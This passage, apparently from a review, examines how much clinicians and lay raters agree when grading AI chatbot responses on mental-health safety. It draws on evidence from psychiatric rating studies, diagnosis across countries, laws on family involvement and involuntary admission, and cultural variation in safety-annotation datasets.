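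Jafari and colleagues argue that this disagreement came from a difference in principle, not confusion about the rubric. In the interviews, C explained that a chatbot cannot know how isolated users are or whom they might consult, so it should always remind them what it is. A accepted less in a single message. More practice with the same scale might not have changed either position.

But a different rubric could have kept them from affecting this grade. If the rubric had separate criteria for whether the response said it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional help, A and C would probably have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about how many points a reminder is worth, but the people writing the rubric, rather than the raters, would have had to settle that.

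### Are there three clinical frameworks?

After the grading, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three frameworks: A put safety first, B engagement, and C cultural context. The grades partly fit this account. For example, B's concern for engagement fits the low harm scores. C described much of the harm as a missed chance to direct someone to help, which is a milder criticism than calling a response dangerous.

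With only one psychiatrist per framework, it is impossible to tell whether the ratings differed because of framework or personality. A treats children and adolescents and had the least experience, while B treats adults and had the most, so differences in patients or experience might also explain some of the disagreement. The interviews took place after the grading and included a question about why the ratings differed, and people can give a coherent reason for a grade they originally gave on instinct.

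Some of the grades suggest that the psychiatrists relied on instinct. Across the psychiatrists, severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so the two items were nearly interchangeable. B's grades for empathy and for boundaries had a correlation of 0.901, although one item is about warmth and the other about disclaimers. Jafari and colleagues take this as a sign that B has a different idea of how the qualities relate. B may also have formed one overall impression of each response and graded both items from it.

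Each psychiatrist graded each response only once, so the data can't show whether a grade for empathy or correctness reflects a settled view or a passing mood. Repeat ratings would help to settle this. C's 332 identical grades are an exception. They must reflect a rule, since nobody would give them by accident. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that, in at least one careful study, experts disagreed enough to put combined labels in doubt. That description is fair, but it claims less than their statement elsewhere that the disagreement is "not measurement error".

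A later poll suggests that the disagreement extends beyond the three people in the study. *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, the university institute that partly funded the research, reports that the team polled more than 100 psychiatrists at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting. They split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The article gives no percentages and does not describe the responses or the answer options, so the split cannot be compared with the study's figures. The psychiatrists were attending a talk about disagreement over AI, so they were not a random sample of the profession. An even split could reflect rival schools of thought, but it could also mean that the psychiatrists found the example hard to judge. The article overstates the evidence when it refers to "the three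 clinical frameworks in use today", since those frameworks come from interviews with three people.

### Physicians in HealthBench

In HealthBench, far more raters answered much simpler questions. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed judgments by 186 physicians, who decided only whether a response met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a response and a criterion.

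To find where the variation in these judgments came from, the researchers fitted a model with one term for the physician and one for the criterion:

| Source | Share of the variance in judgments |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The physicians were therefore about equally strict. A share of 2.4% means a typical physician's rate of "met" judgments was within about 7 percentage points of the average. Seven physicians were unusually strict, lenient or erratic, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

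The remaining 81.8% is partly noise and partly real differences between responses, and the published rates allow a rough estimate of each. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two random judgments in that proportion would differ about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), but the physicians differed 22.5% of the time. Alpha is therefore about 1 − 0.225/0.354, or 0.36. This means roughly 64% of the variance is disagreement about the same case, which is still large but less than 81.8%, and the other 36% is variation that the physicians saw in the same way. Since the criterion accounts for at most 15.8%, at least a fifth of the total must come from real differences between responses that the model counts as "everything else".

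When Borgohain and Mariathas let their model allow for physicians who are strict about some criteria and lenient about others, about half of the variance attributed to the criterion moved to this new term. The term accounts for around 8% of the variance, three times the share for general strictness. In HealthBench, then, differences in physicians' standards for particular criteria seem to matter more than differences in their general strictness. C's treatment of disclaimers in the psychiatrists' study is an extreme example of a standard specific to one criterion.

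The researchers tried many other explanations for the disagreement, with little success. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed significantly in how often their cases caused disputes. Physicians did not agree more when the case seemed to fall within their own specialty, although the researchers guessed each physician's specialty from the cases they received. Vague or value-laden wording in the criteria explained about 1% of the disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed about very good responses and split over middling ones, but part of that pattern is automatic, because a response that everyone approves of is by definition undisputed.

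### Missing facts and uncertain medicine

The most useful result concerns two kinds of uncertainty. A separate group of physicians had labeled some of the conversations according to whether important information was missing or unclear, or whether medicine itself had no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the rates of disagreement:

| Type of conversation | Cases disputed | Odds of a dispute, compared with no uncertainty |
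|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or unclear information | 28.0% | 2.55 |

B, one of the psychiatrists in the other study, explained that grading a response meant imagining who would receive it, and added, "But I might imagine a different person than you do." If a user asks how much of a painkiller to take without mentioning age or kidney disease, a physician who pictures a healthy adult may find a plain answer adequate, while one who pictures a frail patient may find it reckless, even if they agree completely about the medicine. Clinicians may also disagree about the young woman who wants to hide her suicidal thoughts from her family because one pictures loving parents and another a violent father.

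The task may explain why medical uncertainty made no difference. Two physicians who disagree about whether a treatment works can still agree that a response described the evidence as weak, and the criterion may require only that. If they had written the ideal response or decided how many points each criterion was worth, they might well have disagreed. The result therefore does not show that physicians agree about unsettled medical questions.

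It also doesn't show that adding facts would end most disputes, since the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The physicians may also have judged the two kinds of conversation by different criteria. "Asks for the missing information" is harder to judge than "mentions that the evidence is mixed", because a response can ask for only some of the information, or ask too late. Disagreement was in fact highest for seeking context (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), and lowest for expressing uncertainty (19.2%).

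Two gaps in the data limit any conclusion about culture. Exactly two physicians rated about 94% of the cases, so most disputes were one against one, with no majority. The data also has no repeat ratings, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice. They repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

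HealthBench did not test the effect of country either, but its results put an upper limit on part of it. If physicians from one country were stricter about everything, this would appear as a difference between physicians, so it could account for no more than the 2.4% that physicians account for altogether. A country's physicians might instead be stricter about some criteria or some kinds of case, such as whether a response involves the family. That effect would be included in the larger shares, and the 2.4% does not limit it.

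### Panels that agree more

Bentley and colleagues obtained the alpha of 0.77 (95% confidence interval, 0.71 to 0.82) with VERA-MH, the rubric for suicide risk. The six clinicians were two psychologists and four counselors or family therapists, with 8 to 21 years of experience. All worked for Spring Health, the mental health company behind the rubric. They trained together before they began, and after every 30 conversations the researchers checked their agreement and gave them general feedback.

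All three clinicians on a conversation chose the same category for 74.7% of the ratings. Bentley and colleagues report that the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale, which made up 27.5% of the disagreements between pairs. The rubric makes such splits likely because a single serious failing is enough for the worst rating, and a clinician who overlooks it may give the best. The clinicians disagreed most about whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care, splitting in 34% of conversations.

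OpenAI has the most international panel, drawn from a network of clinicians who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with its work on mental health by writing ideal responses, analyzing and rating the model's responses, or giving general advice. Those who rated responses agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable or undesirable. OpenAI calls this "fair" and says the disagreements help it learn where professional opinions differ. It has not published how often the raters chose each label, so outsiders cannot correct the figure for chance agreement. It also gives no breakdown by country or profession.

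The same raters can agree well about one quality of a response and poorly about another. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two raters from a university counseling program code 60 responses to people who were upset or wanted advice. The raters' kappa was 0.80 for how much a response soothed the user, 0.69 for whether it offered another way of seeing the situation, and 0.40 for whether it endorsed the user's own view of events or of other people. With so few responses, the confidence interval for the last figure ran from 0.04 to 0.64. A comforting tone is easy to see in the text, but to identify an endorsement, a rater has to decide whether the response agrees with the user or only sympathizes.

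*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a similar spread among experts rating empathy in supportive conversations. Their alpha ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 depending on the component of empathy, so the median of 0.55 doesn't show how much their agreement varied.

Raters can agree without clinical training. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Zeneli and colleagues, 2026) studied AI responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help. The researchers tried the questions on practice examples and reworded the questions that caused disagreement. Two raters with no clinical background then answered the questions for 64 responses and reached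 a kappa of 0.80.

### Why the figures are so far apart

The table compares the main studies. The two figures marked with an asterisk are calculations from the published counts and rates.

| Study | Raters | Judgment | Pairs in exact agreement | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Eight qualities, graded 1–5 | 32–38% | ICC 0.09–0.30 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians | Criterion met or not | About 78% | Alpha about 0.36* |
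| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Desirable or undesirable | 71–77% | Not published |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians, one employer | Four categories on five dimensions | 83%* | Alpha 0.77 |
| Chi and colleagues | 2 raters from a counseling program | Three kinds of behavior | Not published | Kappa 0.40–0.80 |
| Reese and colleagues | 2 raters without clinical training | Seven yes-or-no questions | Not published | Kappa 0.80 |

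Part of the gap between the alphas, 0.36 for HealthBench and 0.77 for VERA-MH, comes from how alpha corrects for chance agreement. Pairs of clinicians agreed at similar rates, about 78% of the time in HealthBench and 83% with VERA-MH. But the VERA-MH clinicians spread their ratings over four categories, so random ratings would differ 72% of the time, compared with 35% for HealthBench, where most ratings fell in one of two categories. If the HealthBench physicians had also agreed 83% of the time, their alpha would still have been only 0.52. Ratings were even more lopsided in Japan, where physicians who reviewed the adapted criteria of Hisada and colleagues agreed 93.7% of the time but had a kappa near zero.

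The choice of cases also affects how often clinicians agree. The VERA-MH conversations ranged from users with no suicide risk to users in immediate danger, and the clinicians put 31% of their ratings in the best category and 24% in the most harmful one. Clear successes and failures are easy to agree on. OpenAI, by contrast, selected difficult conversations in which its models were likely to go wrong, so its experts might agree more often about ordinary ones. In *ClinConsensus*, two separate groups of Chinese physicians graded the same responses from 23 model runs. Some of their weakest agreement was on plausible responses that omitted something important, such as when to go to the emergency room.

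A shared workplace probably helps raters agree, since colleagues who train and get feedback together will settle many small questions the same way. The VERA-MH study cannot show how much this contributed, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere. But shared training is not enough. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study all trained in the United States and discussed practice examples for 90 minutes, and their agreement was still poor.

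The rubric's wording seems to matter most. Reese and colleagues' raters, who had specific questions and no clinical training, agreed far more than psychiatrists using broad five-point scales. VERA-MH also settles in advance the question that divided A and C. Its rubric rates failing to remind the user that they are talking to an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm", so a clinician in C's position would have had to accept that rating, and one in A's position could not have called the response best practice.

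HealthBench fits this explanation less well, because its physicians also answered yes-or-no questions but agreed only modestly. However, many of its criteria call for judgment, and the physicians had to apply them to thousands of different conversations. Reese and colleagues used only 16 user messages, all about psychosis, and reworded their questions until the raters agreed.

Even when raters agree closely using a specific rubric, other experts may not accept the rubric. OpenAI published an example of how it wants ChatGPT to respond to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The response says that no aircraft or outside force can do this, suggests calming exercises such as naming five things in view, recommends talking to a professional or a trusted friend, and asks the user to keep talking. Under Reese and colleagues' rubric, the response would earn credit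 for recommending a professional, but it would be faulted for challenging a delusion, giving advice beyond a referral, and encouraging the user to continue the conversation.

Clinicians contributed to both standards. Reese and colleagues argue that challenging a delusion may push users to look for evidence that it is true, and that nobody has yet shown that a chatbot can give people with psychosis safe advice. They also cite guidance that encourages clinicians to help patients re-examine their beliefs, which is hard to do without questioning those beliefs. Two raters using the same standard, whichever it was, could agree almost perfectly, but a chatbot that learned to satisfy raters using one standard would lose points with raters using the other.

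## Do clinicians from different countries judge the same patient differently?

Neither HealthBench nor OpenAI's mental health panel shows whether clinicians from different countries grade the same response differently. Psychiatry has better evidence, because researchers since the 1960s have shown the same patients to clinicians in several countries and compared their judgments. The early studies found very large differences in diagnosis. Shared methods removed much of these differences, but trained clinicians still score some symptoms differently. Countries also differ on what a clinician should do after diagnosis.

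### Schizophrenia in New York and London

Around 1960, first hospital admissions for schizophrenia were about 50% more common in the United States than in England and Wales, while the rate for manic-depressive psychosis was nine times as high in England and Wales as in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry*. The populations might have differed, or doctors might have been giving different names to the same conditions.

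The US–UK Diagnostic Project tested this by having its own psychiatrists interview newly admitted patients in both New York and London. They used the same semi-structured interview and the same diagnostic rules in both cities:

| Who made the diagnosis | Schizophrenia, New York | Schizophrenia, London |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors | About 62% | About 34% |
| Project psychiatrists | About 29% | About 35% |

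The gap disappeared when one team diagnosed everyone, so most of it had come from the doctors.

In the same project, Kendell, Cooper and colleagues showed videotaped interviews with three American and five English patients to large audiences of psychiatrists in both countries (*Diagnostic criteria of American and British psychiatrists*, 1971). The audiences disagreed sharply about some patients. The American concept of schizophrenia included part of what British psychiatrists called depression, and much of what they called mania, neurosis or personality disorder. In the most quoted result, 69% of the Americans and 2% of the British diagnosed one patient with schizophrenia. Because everyone watched the same interviews, differences in questioning could not explain the disagreement.

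This American habit was fairly new. At one New York psychiatric hospital, doctors had diagnosed schizophrenia in 28% of a sample of patients from 1932–1941 and in 77% of a sample from 1947–1956. When 16 American-trained psychiatrists later reviewed the same records, they diagnosed it in 42% of the first sample and 47% of the second. Between the two periods, American psychiatry had become much more psychoanalytic. A country's way of judging patients can evidently change within a single doctor's career, so it is unlikely to be a deep part of the culture.

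### The WHO's nine-country study

The US–UK project relied on a small team, but the World Health Organization wanted to know whether psychiatrists who had trained and worked in very different places could learn to use one method. *WHO International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia* (Sartorius, Shapiro and colleagues, 1972) describes how local teams in Colombia, Czechoslovakia, Denmark, India, Nigeria, Taiwan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States assessed 1,202 patients. An initial assessment could take five hours and produced about 1,600 items of information. Its core was the Present State Examination, a guide that lists what to ask and observe but lets the psychiatrist run the interview flexibly.

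Two psychiatrists from the same center rated every sixth patient at the same time but independently, for 189 interviews in all. To compare centers, psychiatrists from several of them rated 21 interviews, some live and some on film or videotape. Sartorius and colleagues call the reliability satisfactory and say the psychiatrists needed relatively little training. Every center had patients with a similar picture of schizophrenia.

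Psychiatrists still agreed more with colleagues at their own center than with those at other centers. The preliminary report gives no coefficients, so the size of that difference is unclear, and 21 interviews would not have measured it precisely. Psychiatrists also agreed more about what patients told them than about how patients behaved. A rater mostly just has to record that a patient says he hears voices, but judging whether his face shows too little emotion requires some idea of how much emotion is normal, which may well differ from place to place.

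### The same videotape, scored in different countries

When clinicians judge AI responses, they give each quality a number, which is closer to using a rating scale than to making a diagnosis. In *Cross-cultural differences in rating hyperactive-disruptive behaviors in children* (1992), Mann and colleagues had 37 mental health professionals from China (8), Indonesia (12), Japan (9) and the United States (8) rate videotapes of four eight-year-old boys in individual and group activities. All the clinicians used the same criteria, but those from China and Indonesia scored the boys as significantly more hyperactive and disruptive than those from Japan and the United States did.

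Uniform criteria therefore did not close the gap. The Japanese clinicians sided with the Americans, so the pattern does not fit a contrast between East and West. But with only 8 to 12 raters per country, a few strict individuals could have shifted a national average. The results fit the history of the diagnosis better than they fit any theory of Asian culture. *Hyperactive Around the World?* cites a 1984 article reporting that hyperactivity was the main problem in 30–40% of the cases seen by North American child psychiatrists, while two linked London hospitals had seen only 73 hyperactive children between 1968 and 1980. The London psychiatrist Eric Taylor thought that British colleagues were failing to separate hyperactivity from conduct disorder, a common British diagnosis, and suspected that Americans diagnosed hyperactivity too often.

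Clinicians from different countries can score the same patient differently even when they have experience with the scale. *Culture and assessment of manic symptoms* (Mackin, Targum and colleagues, 2006) studied 126 English-speaking clinicians who were qualifying as raters for international drug trials: 82 from the United States, 24 from India and 20 from the United Kingdom. All had worked with bipolar disorder and the Young Mania Rating Scale. When they scored interviews with two Americans who had mania, the British raters' totals differed significantly from those of both other groups (P < 0.001 for each). The American and Indian raters' totals did not differ significantly (P = 0.28).

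Because both patients were American, the study cannot show whether British clinicians differed because they have a different threshold for mania in general or because they have trouble judging what is normal for an American. Showing every group some British and Indian patients as well would have helped. Mackin (2007), in *Authors' reply*, accepts that the study had few patients and few clinicians, and calls it a starting point.

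A much larger study, *A rasch model to test the cross-cultural validity* (Khan, Yavorsky and colleagues, 2013), analyzed PANSS scores from 1,169 raters in six regions. The PANSS is a 30-item scale for the symptoms of schizophrenia, with each item scored from 1 to 7. After training, each rater scored one of 13 American videos in which actors played the patients. Raters had to reach an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.80 with an expert panel to be certified. Within each region, the ICC for the total score was between 0.97 and 0.99.

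Those last figures describe the averaged scores of many raters, so they can be high even when individual raters are not very reliable. If the average covers all 126 raters in Northern Europe, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.97 even when a single rater's reliability is only about 0.22. The certification requirement is stronger evidence that individual raters had learned the scale.

Raters from different regions still scored some items differently. Khan and colleagues compared raters who had given similar overall scores on a group of symptoms, and checked whether those from different regions gave the same score on each item. In four of the five regions outside the United States, raters scored suspiciousness lower than comparable Americans did, and in four of the five they scored hostility higher. Most of these differences were slight to moderate, and the largest were in Southern Europe.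 Two raters can therefore give the same total score while describing rather different symptoms.

Culture could explain the differences, but so could translation, because many raters relied on subtitles or transcripts. Raters in different regions may also have watched different mixtures of the 13 videos. Even if training removed all the differences, it might teach clinicians everywhere to see patients as Americans do. *Challenges in conducting psychiatry studies in India* points out that Indian raters usually train on Western patients, and that some of the lessons don't carry over to the patients they later assess.

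### How reliable are diagnoses today?

In 1980, the third edition of the American diagnostic manual, DSM-III, replaced loose descriptions of disorders with explicit criteria. Its field trials reported high agreement. The trials for DSM-5, in the United States and Canada, had two clinicians assess the same patient on separate occasions, and found much less. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, set the kappas side by side:

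| Diagnosis | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.83* | 0.56 |
| Depression | 0.83* | 0.28 |
| Anxiety | 0.72 | 0.20 |

*One figure for all mood disorders together.

Part of the drop comes from differences in how the trials worked and from the broader groups in DSM-III's figures. But 0.28 is low for such a common diagnosis. If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30 of 100 patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that only about 15 patients received the diagnosis from both. Psychiatrists have also relaxed their labels for levels of agreement. In the 1970s, statisticians and psychiatrists reviewing the field accepted only a kappa above 0.7 as satisfactory, whereas in the DSM-5 trials anything from 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good".

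Clinicians appear to agree more when they use the WHO's own manual, ICD-11. According to *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*, the manual's field studies involved 19,000 professionals from 165 countries. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* describes agreement between clinicians on depression as substantial. The main reliability study, which Geoffrey Reed and colleagues published in 2018, covered about 1,800 adult patients in 13 countries. Kappas ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a mild but lasting depression, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder.

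The two clinicians in the ICD-11 study sat in on the same interview, so both heard the same answers. In the DSM-5 trials, a patient could tell one clinician about a loss of interest in life and not mention it to the other. The ICD-11 pairs also worked at the same site. Their kappas show that Mexican clinicians can agree with each other, as can Japanese clinicians, but the study didn't test whether a Mexican and a Japanese clinician would agree.

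Boberg and colleagues come closer to testing that. They sent written cases to 1,038 doctors who worked in adult psychiatry in 19 countries in Europe and South America. Each doctor received two of nine cases, translated into the local language, and picked a diagnosis for each from a list of 30. Two doctors given the same case picked the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, and alpha was 0.48.

Agreement varied widely between cases. On one case, 94% of doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, and on another, 88% diagnosed depression. On a third, which the researchers had written to depict schizophrenia, 45% chose a personality disorder and 43% chose schizophrenia. Psychiatrists did not agree significantly more than doctors still in training, and decades of experience made no significant difference.

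Clinicians recognized depression easily in written cases but had trouble agreeing on it in the DSM-5 trials. When they read a written case, they don't have to work out what the patient said or which details matter. In real clinics, much of the disagreement may arise before anyone applies a criterion. Similarly, the HealthBench physicians disagreed more when a conversation left out important facts.

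Boberg and colleagues argue that the doctors who missed schizophrenia were using different "interpretive frameworks", because their wrong answers clustered. In one case, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder, apparently because the obsessions stood out more than the signs of psychosis. The clustering shows that the doctors weren't guessing at random. But each doctor saw at most two cases, once each, so the study can't show that any of them consistently interprets such patients in a particular way, and a misleading detail in a case could produce the same cluster.

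### When the diagnosis itself may not fit

Clinicians can agree closely on a diagnosis even when the category doesn't make sense for the patient. In 1977, Arthur Kleinman, an American psychiatrist and anthropologist, coined the term *category fallacy* for the mistake of applying one culture's diagnosis in another without checking that it means anything there. Clinicians who look for people who match the description will probably find some, and can become very consistent at identifying them.

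The anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere illustrated the mistake with the cultures reversed. Many men in South Asia attribute weakness and worry to a loss of semen. If a South Asian psychiatrist wrote criteria for this illness and trained American colleagues to apply them, the colleagues could find tired, anxious American men who met the criteria. Their diagnoses might agree well enough to give an excellent kappa, but would still seem absurd to the patients.

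In the early 1980s, Kleinman examined 100 patients in Hunan, China, whose doctors had diagnosed neurasthenia, a disorder of exhaustion, headaches and poor sleep. He found that 87 met the American criteria for major depression. The Chinese doctors may have missed the depression, or the American criteria may have singled out low mood from an illness that the patients experienced mainly in their bodies and connected with troubles at work and in politics. Kleinman thought that they were depressed, and antidepressants relieved many of their symptoms. But many still considered themselves ill while the troubles in their lives went on.

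Kleinman raised a related objection to the WHO's pilot study. Its teams admitted only patients who had at least one symptom from a set list, which would have excluded people whose illness took an unfamiliar form. Some of the similarity between countries may therefore have come from how the teams chose patients.

Patients' own words can also mislead a clinician. In 1981 the anthropologist Mark Nichter introduced the term *idioms of distress* for the ways people in a particular community express suffering. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe, for example, may complain of *kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much". If a woman tells a nurse that thinking too much is giving her headaches and keeping her awake, a nurse who offers only a painkiller may miss a serious depression. But people also use the word for ordinary worry, and for the cause of an illness as well as its symptoms, so it isn't equivalent to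 "depression". The nurse has to ask what is on the woman's mind, and whether she has thought of ending her life.

DSM-5 includes 16 questions, called the *Cultural Formulation Interview*, to help clinicians take a patient's culture into account. The clinician asks how patients would describe the problem to their family or community, what they think caused it, what help they have already sought, and whether they worry that differences between their background and the clinician's will lead to misunderstandings. If a man says that his dead mother speaks to him at night, a clinician might record a hallucination and suspect psychosis. But if his answers show that his relatives expect to hear from the recently dead and find it comforting, grief becomes a more likely explanation, although the clinician should still check for other symptoms.

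A consultation service in Montreal tested an older version of this approach on patients referred by other clinicians. It changed the diagnosis to something else for 34 of the 70 patients referred with a psychotic disorder, and to a psychotic disorder for only 12 of the 253 others. Clinicians had often referred these patients because culture seemed to complicate the case, so misdiagnosis is probably less common in ordinary clinics. No outside standard confirmed the new diagnoses.

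### Should the clinician involve her family?

Two clinicians might agree that a young woman who is hiding her suicidal thoughts from her parents is depressed and in danger, but disagree about what to do because they work under different laws and expectations.

The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, advises that they should usually respect a capable adult's refusal to let them share information, even if the refusal puts the patient's own life at risk. A British psychiatrist who agreed not to phone the woman's parents could be following good practice, if the woman was able to make that decision.

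Under China's Mental Health Law of 2013, a hospital needs the consent of a guardian, usually a relative, to admit someone against their will if they have a severe mental disorder and are a danger only to themselves. A psychiatrist there who left the parents out might be unable to get the woman into hospital. In California, police officers and authorized professionals can hold someone who is a danger to themselves for up to 72 hours, even if the family objects.

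Countries admit psychiatric patients involuntarily at very different rates. Luke Sheridan Rains and colleagues compared 22 countries in 2019 and found that annual rates ranged from 14.5 involuntary admissions per 100,000 people in Italy to 282 in Austria. They found no link between these rates and features of each country's law. Countries with more psychiatric beds and higher incomes tended to have more involuntary admissions, so a clinician's sense of when to force an admission may depend more on local practice and resources than on the law.

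The law also affects how dangerous it is to ask for help. In 2023, the WHO counted at least 23 countries where attempted suicide was a crime. India's old penal code allowed up to a year in prison. A 2017 law largely prevented prosecutions by presuming that anyone who attempted suicide was under severe stress, and the new 2024 criminal code dropped the general offense. Such laws punish attempts and not thoughts, so the young woman would not be confessing to a crime. But if she had already taken an overdose, calling the police could lead to charges against her in a country with such a law. A clinician there might prefer a response that directs her to a hospital or a trusted doctor first, and would have to know whether the hospital reports attempts.

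Clinicians may also disagree if she says that she would rather talk to her pastor. Healers and religious leaders are often the first to see people with mental illness where there are few psychiatrists. A trial in Ghana and Nigeria followed 307 people with psychosis who were staying with traditional or faith healers. Some of the healers worked with primary care staff, who could prescribe medication. After six months, their patients had an average PANSS score of about 53, compared with about 68 for the others, where a lower score means fewer symptoms. The trial supports cooperation with healers, not sending people to healers alone. Human rights investigators have found people in chains at some prayer camps in Ghana. A clinician from the region might ask which pastor she has in mind, while one from elsewhere might reject the idea, or approve of it out of respect for her faith without knowing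 the risks.

These differences affect some lines of the rubric for her case much more than others. A British and a Chinese psychiatrist could easily disagree about the 5 points for encouraging her to tell a family member. They would probably agree that the chatbot should lose points for "we can keep this between us for now". A British doctor who keeps a secret from her parents would still tell colleagues who also treat her, and no clinician in either country would want a suicidal patient to think that one confidant is enough.

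### Differences within a country

Differences between clinicians in the same country can be larger than the differences between countries, so knowing that a psychiatrist is British or Chinese may not be enough to predict how they will judge a patient. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, who agreed poorly, all trained in the United States.

Diagnoses can differ even between neighboring hospitals. *Variability in clinical diagnoses during the ICD-8 and ICD-10 era* (Nordgaard, Jessen and colleagues, 2016) compared diagnoses at five psychiatric departments in greater Copenhagen. The departments had identical duties, each took patients from its own area whatever their diagnosis, and Denmark had no private psychiatric hospitals where some of those patients might have gone instead. This rules out many explanations other than differences in how clinicians diagnose, but the populations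 of the areas may still have differed. Boberg and colleagues cite the study as part of the evidence that modern criteria did not solve psychiatry's reliability problem.

Patients in one city can differ just as much about the role of the family. A 1995 survey asked 800 older people in Los Angeles whether a doctor should tell a patient about a cancer that has spread. 87% of European Americans said yes, compared with 47% of Korean Americans, who were more likely to want the family to handle such news.

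Researchers can only compare the two kinds of difference if they publish results by country, and Boberg and colleagues pooled theirs. In the case where 45% of doctors chose a personality disorder and 43% chose schizophrenia, doctors in every country may have split in about those proportions, so knowing a doctor's country wouldn't help predict the diagnosis. Or nearly all the doctors in some countries may have chosen one diagnosis and nearly all those in the remaining countries the other, as almost happened with the patient on the American and British videotapes. Both patterns would produce the same percentages and the same alpha.

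The objection is strongest against treating country as an explanation for everything, and weaker where the law sets the options. Two psychiatrists in Shanghai may disagree about whether the young woman should confide in her parents, but both will need a guardian's consent to admit her to hospital against her will if she is a danger only to herself.

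## How much do safety ratings vary with culture?

Most studies that compare safety ratings across countries ask members of the public, not clinicians. In these studies, raters' strictness varies far more within cultures than between them. But on some items, most raters from one culture see a problem where most raters from another see none.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

The dataset with the most raters, D3, concerns offensive language. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries for *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* and grouped the countries into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English-language social media comments on a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). At least three people from every region rated each comment.

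Average grades ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the region that includes China to 1.19 in the Arab region. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, but with about 150,000 grades, even small differences will be statistically significant. Davani and colleagues estimated that individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in grades, countries for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%.

Half of the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language. Ratings differed somewhat less between regions in that half, but the gap remained. Shared criteria had also failed to eliminate cultural differences among the clinicians who rated videotapes of hyperactive boys.

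Some of the gap may reflect who signed up. Chinese raters gave the lowest grades, averaging below 0.6, but more than two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country. All the raters also said they read and write English well, and Egyptians who do may judge comments differently from other Egyptians.

The raters also filled in a questionnaire about their moral values. Their grades were 0.14 higher for each point they scored above their country's average on caring about protecting others from harm. The researchers conclude that a person's own values matter more than the average values of their country. However, their estimate for the country average was larger, at 0.27, and may have missed statistical significance only because the study covered so few countries.

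### Conversations with a chatbot

DICES is closer to the work that clinicians do for AI companies. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 173 raters in the United States and India to judge 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They discarded the ratings from 13 unreliable raters. Each conversation had 60 to 70 ratings, compared with three to five in most such projects.

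Raters answered 24 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" labeled the whole conversation unsafe. This rule magnifies differences in strictness. If a rater has a 1% chance of answering yes to each question, independently of the others, 21% of conversations will be labeled unsafe. With a 2% chance, the figure is 38%.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an early analysis of DICES, used models with terms for race, gender, age and education, but not country. A difference between Indian and American raters could therefore appear only through another term, such as South Asian ethnicity.

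### Eight datasets and a map of values

Saakyan and colleagues made the missing comparison, both here and for other datasets. They screened 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets, including D3 and DICES, that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from.

They used the Inglehart-Welzel map to get from countries to cultures. It places countries according to how their residents answered the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in political decisions. The two axes explain more than 70% of the variance between countries in the survey.

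The first axis includes attitudes to suicide. People with traditional values tend to reject it, along with divorce, abortion and euthanasia. But two people who think suicide is wrong could still disagree about whether a chatbot should urge the young woman to tell her parents.

The map also groups countries into zones with similar values and histories. A zone can include countries that are far apart, such as the Philippines in the Latin American zone. Where possible, the researchers assigned raters to a zone by country of birth or longest residence, because recent immigrants may not have adopted the values of their new country.

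Their multilevel models then measured how much of the difference in strictness between raters disappeared when they added the rater's zone:

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Rater variance explained by zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI images | 379 | 18.4% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.6% |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 4,309 | 5.2% |
| Severity | How upsetting harmful topics are | 1,416 | 3.3% |
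| DIVE | Safety of AI images | 636 | 2.6% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 1.7%* |
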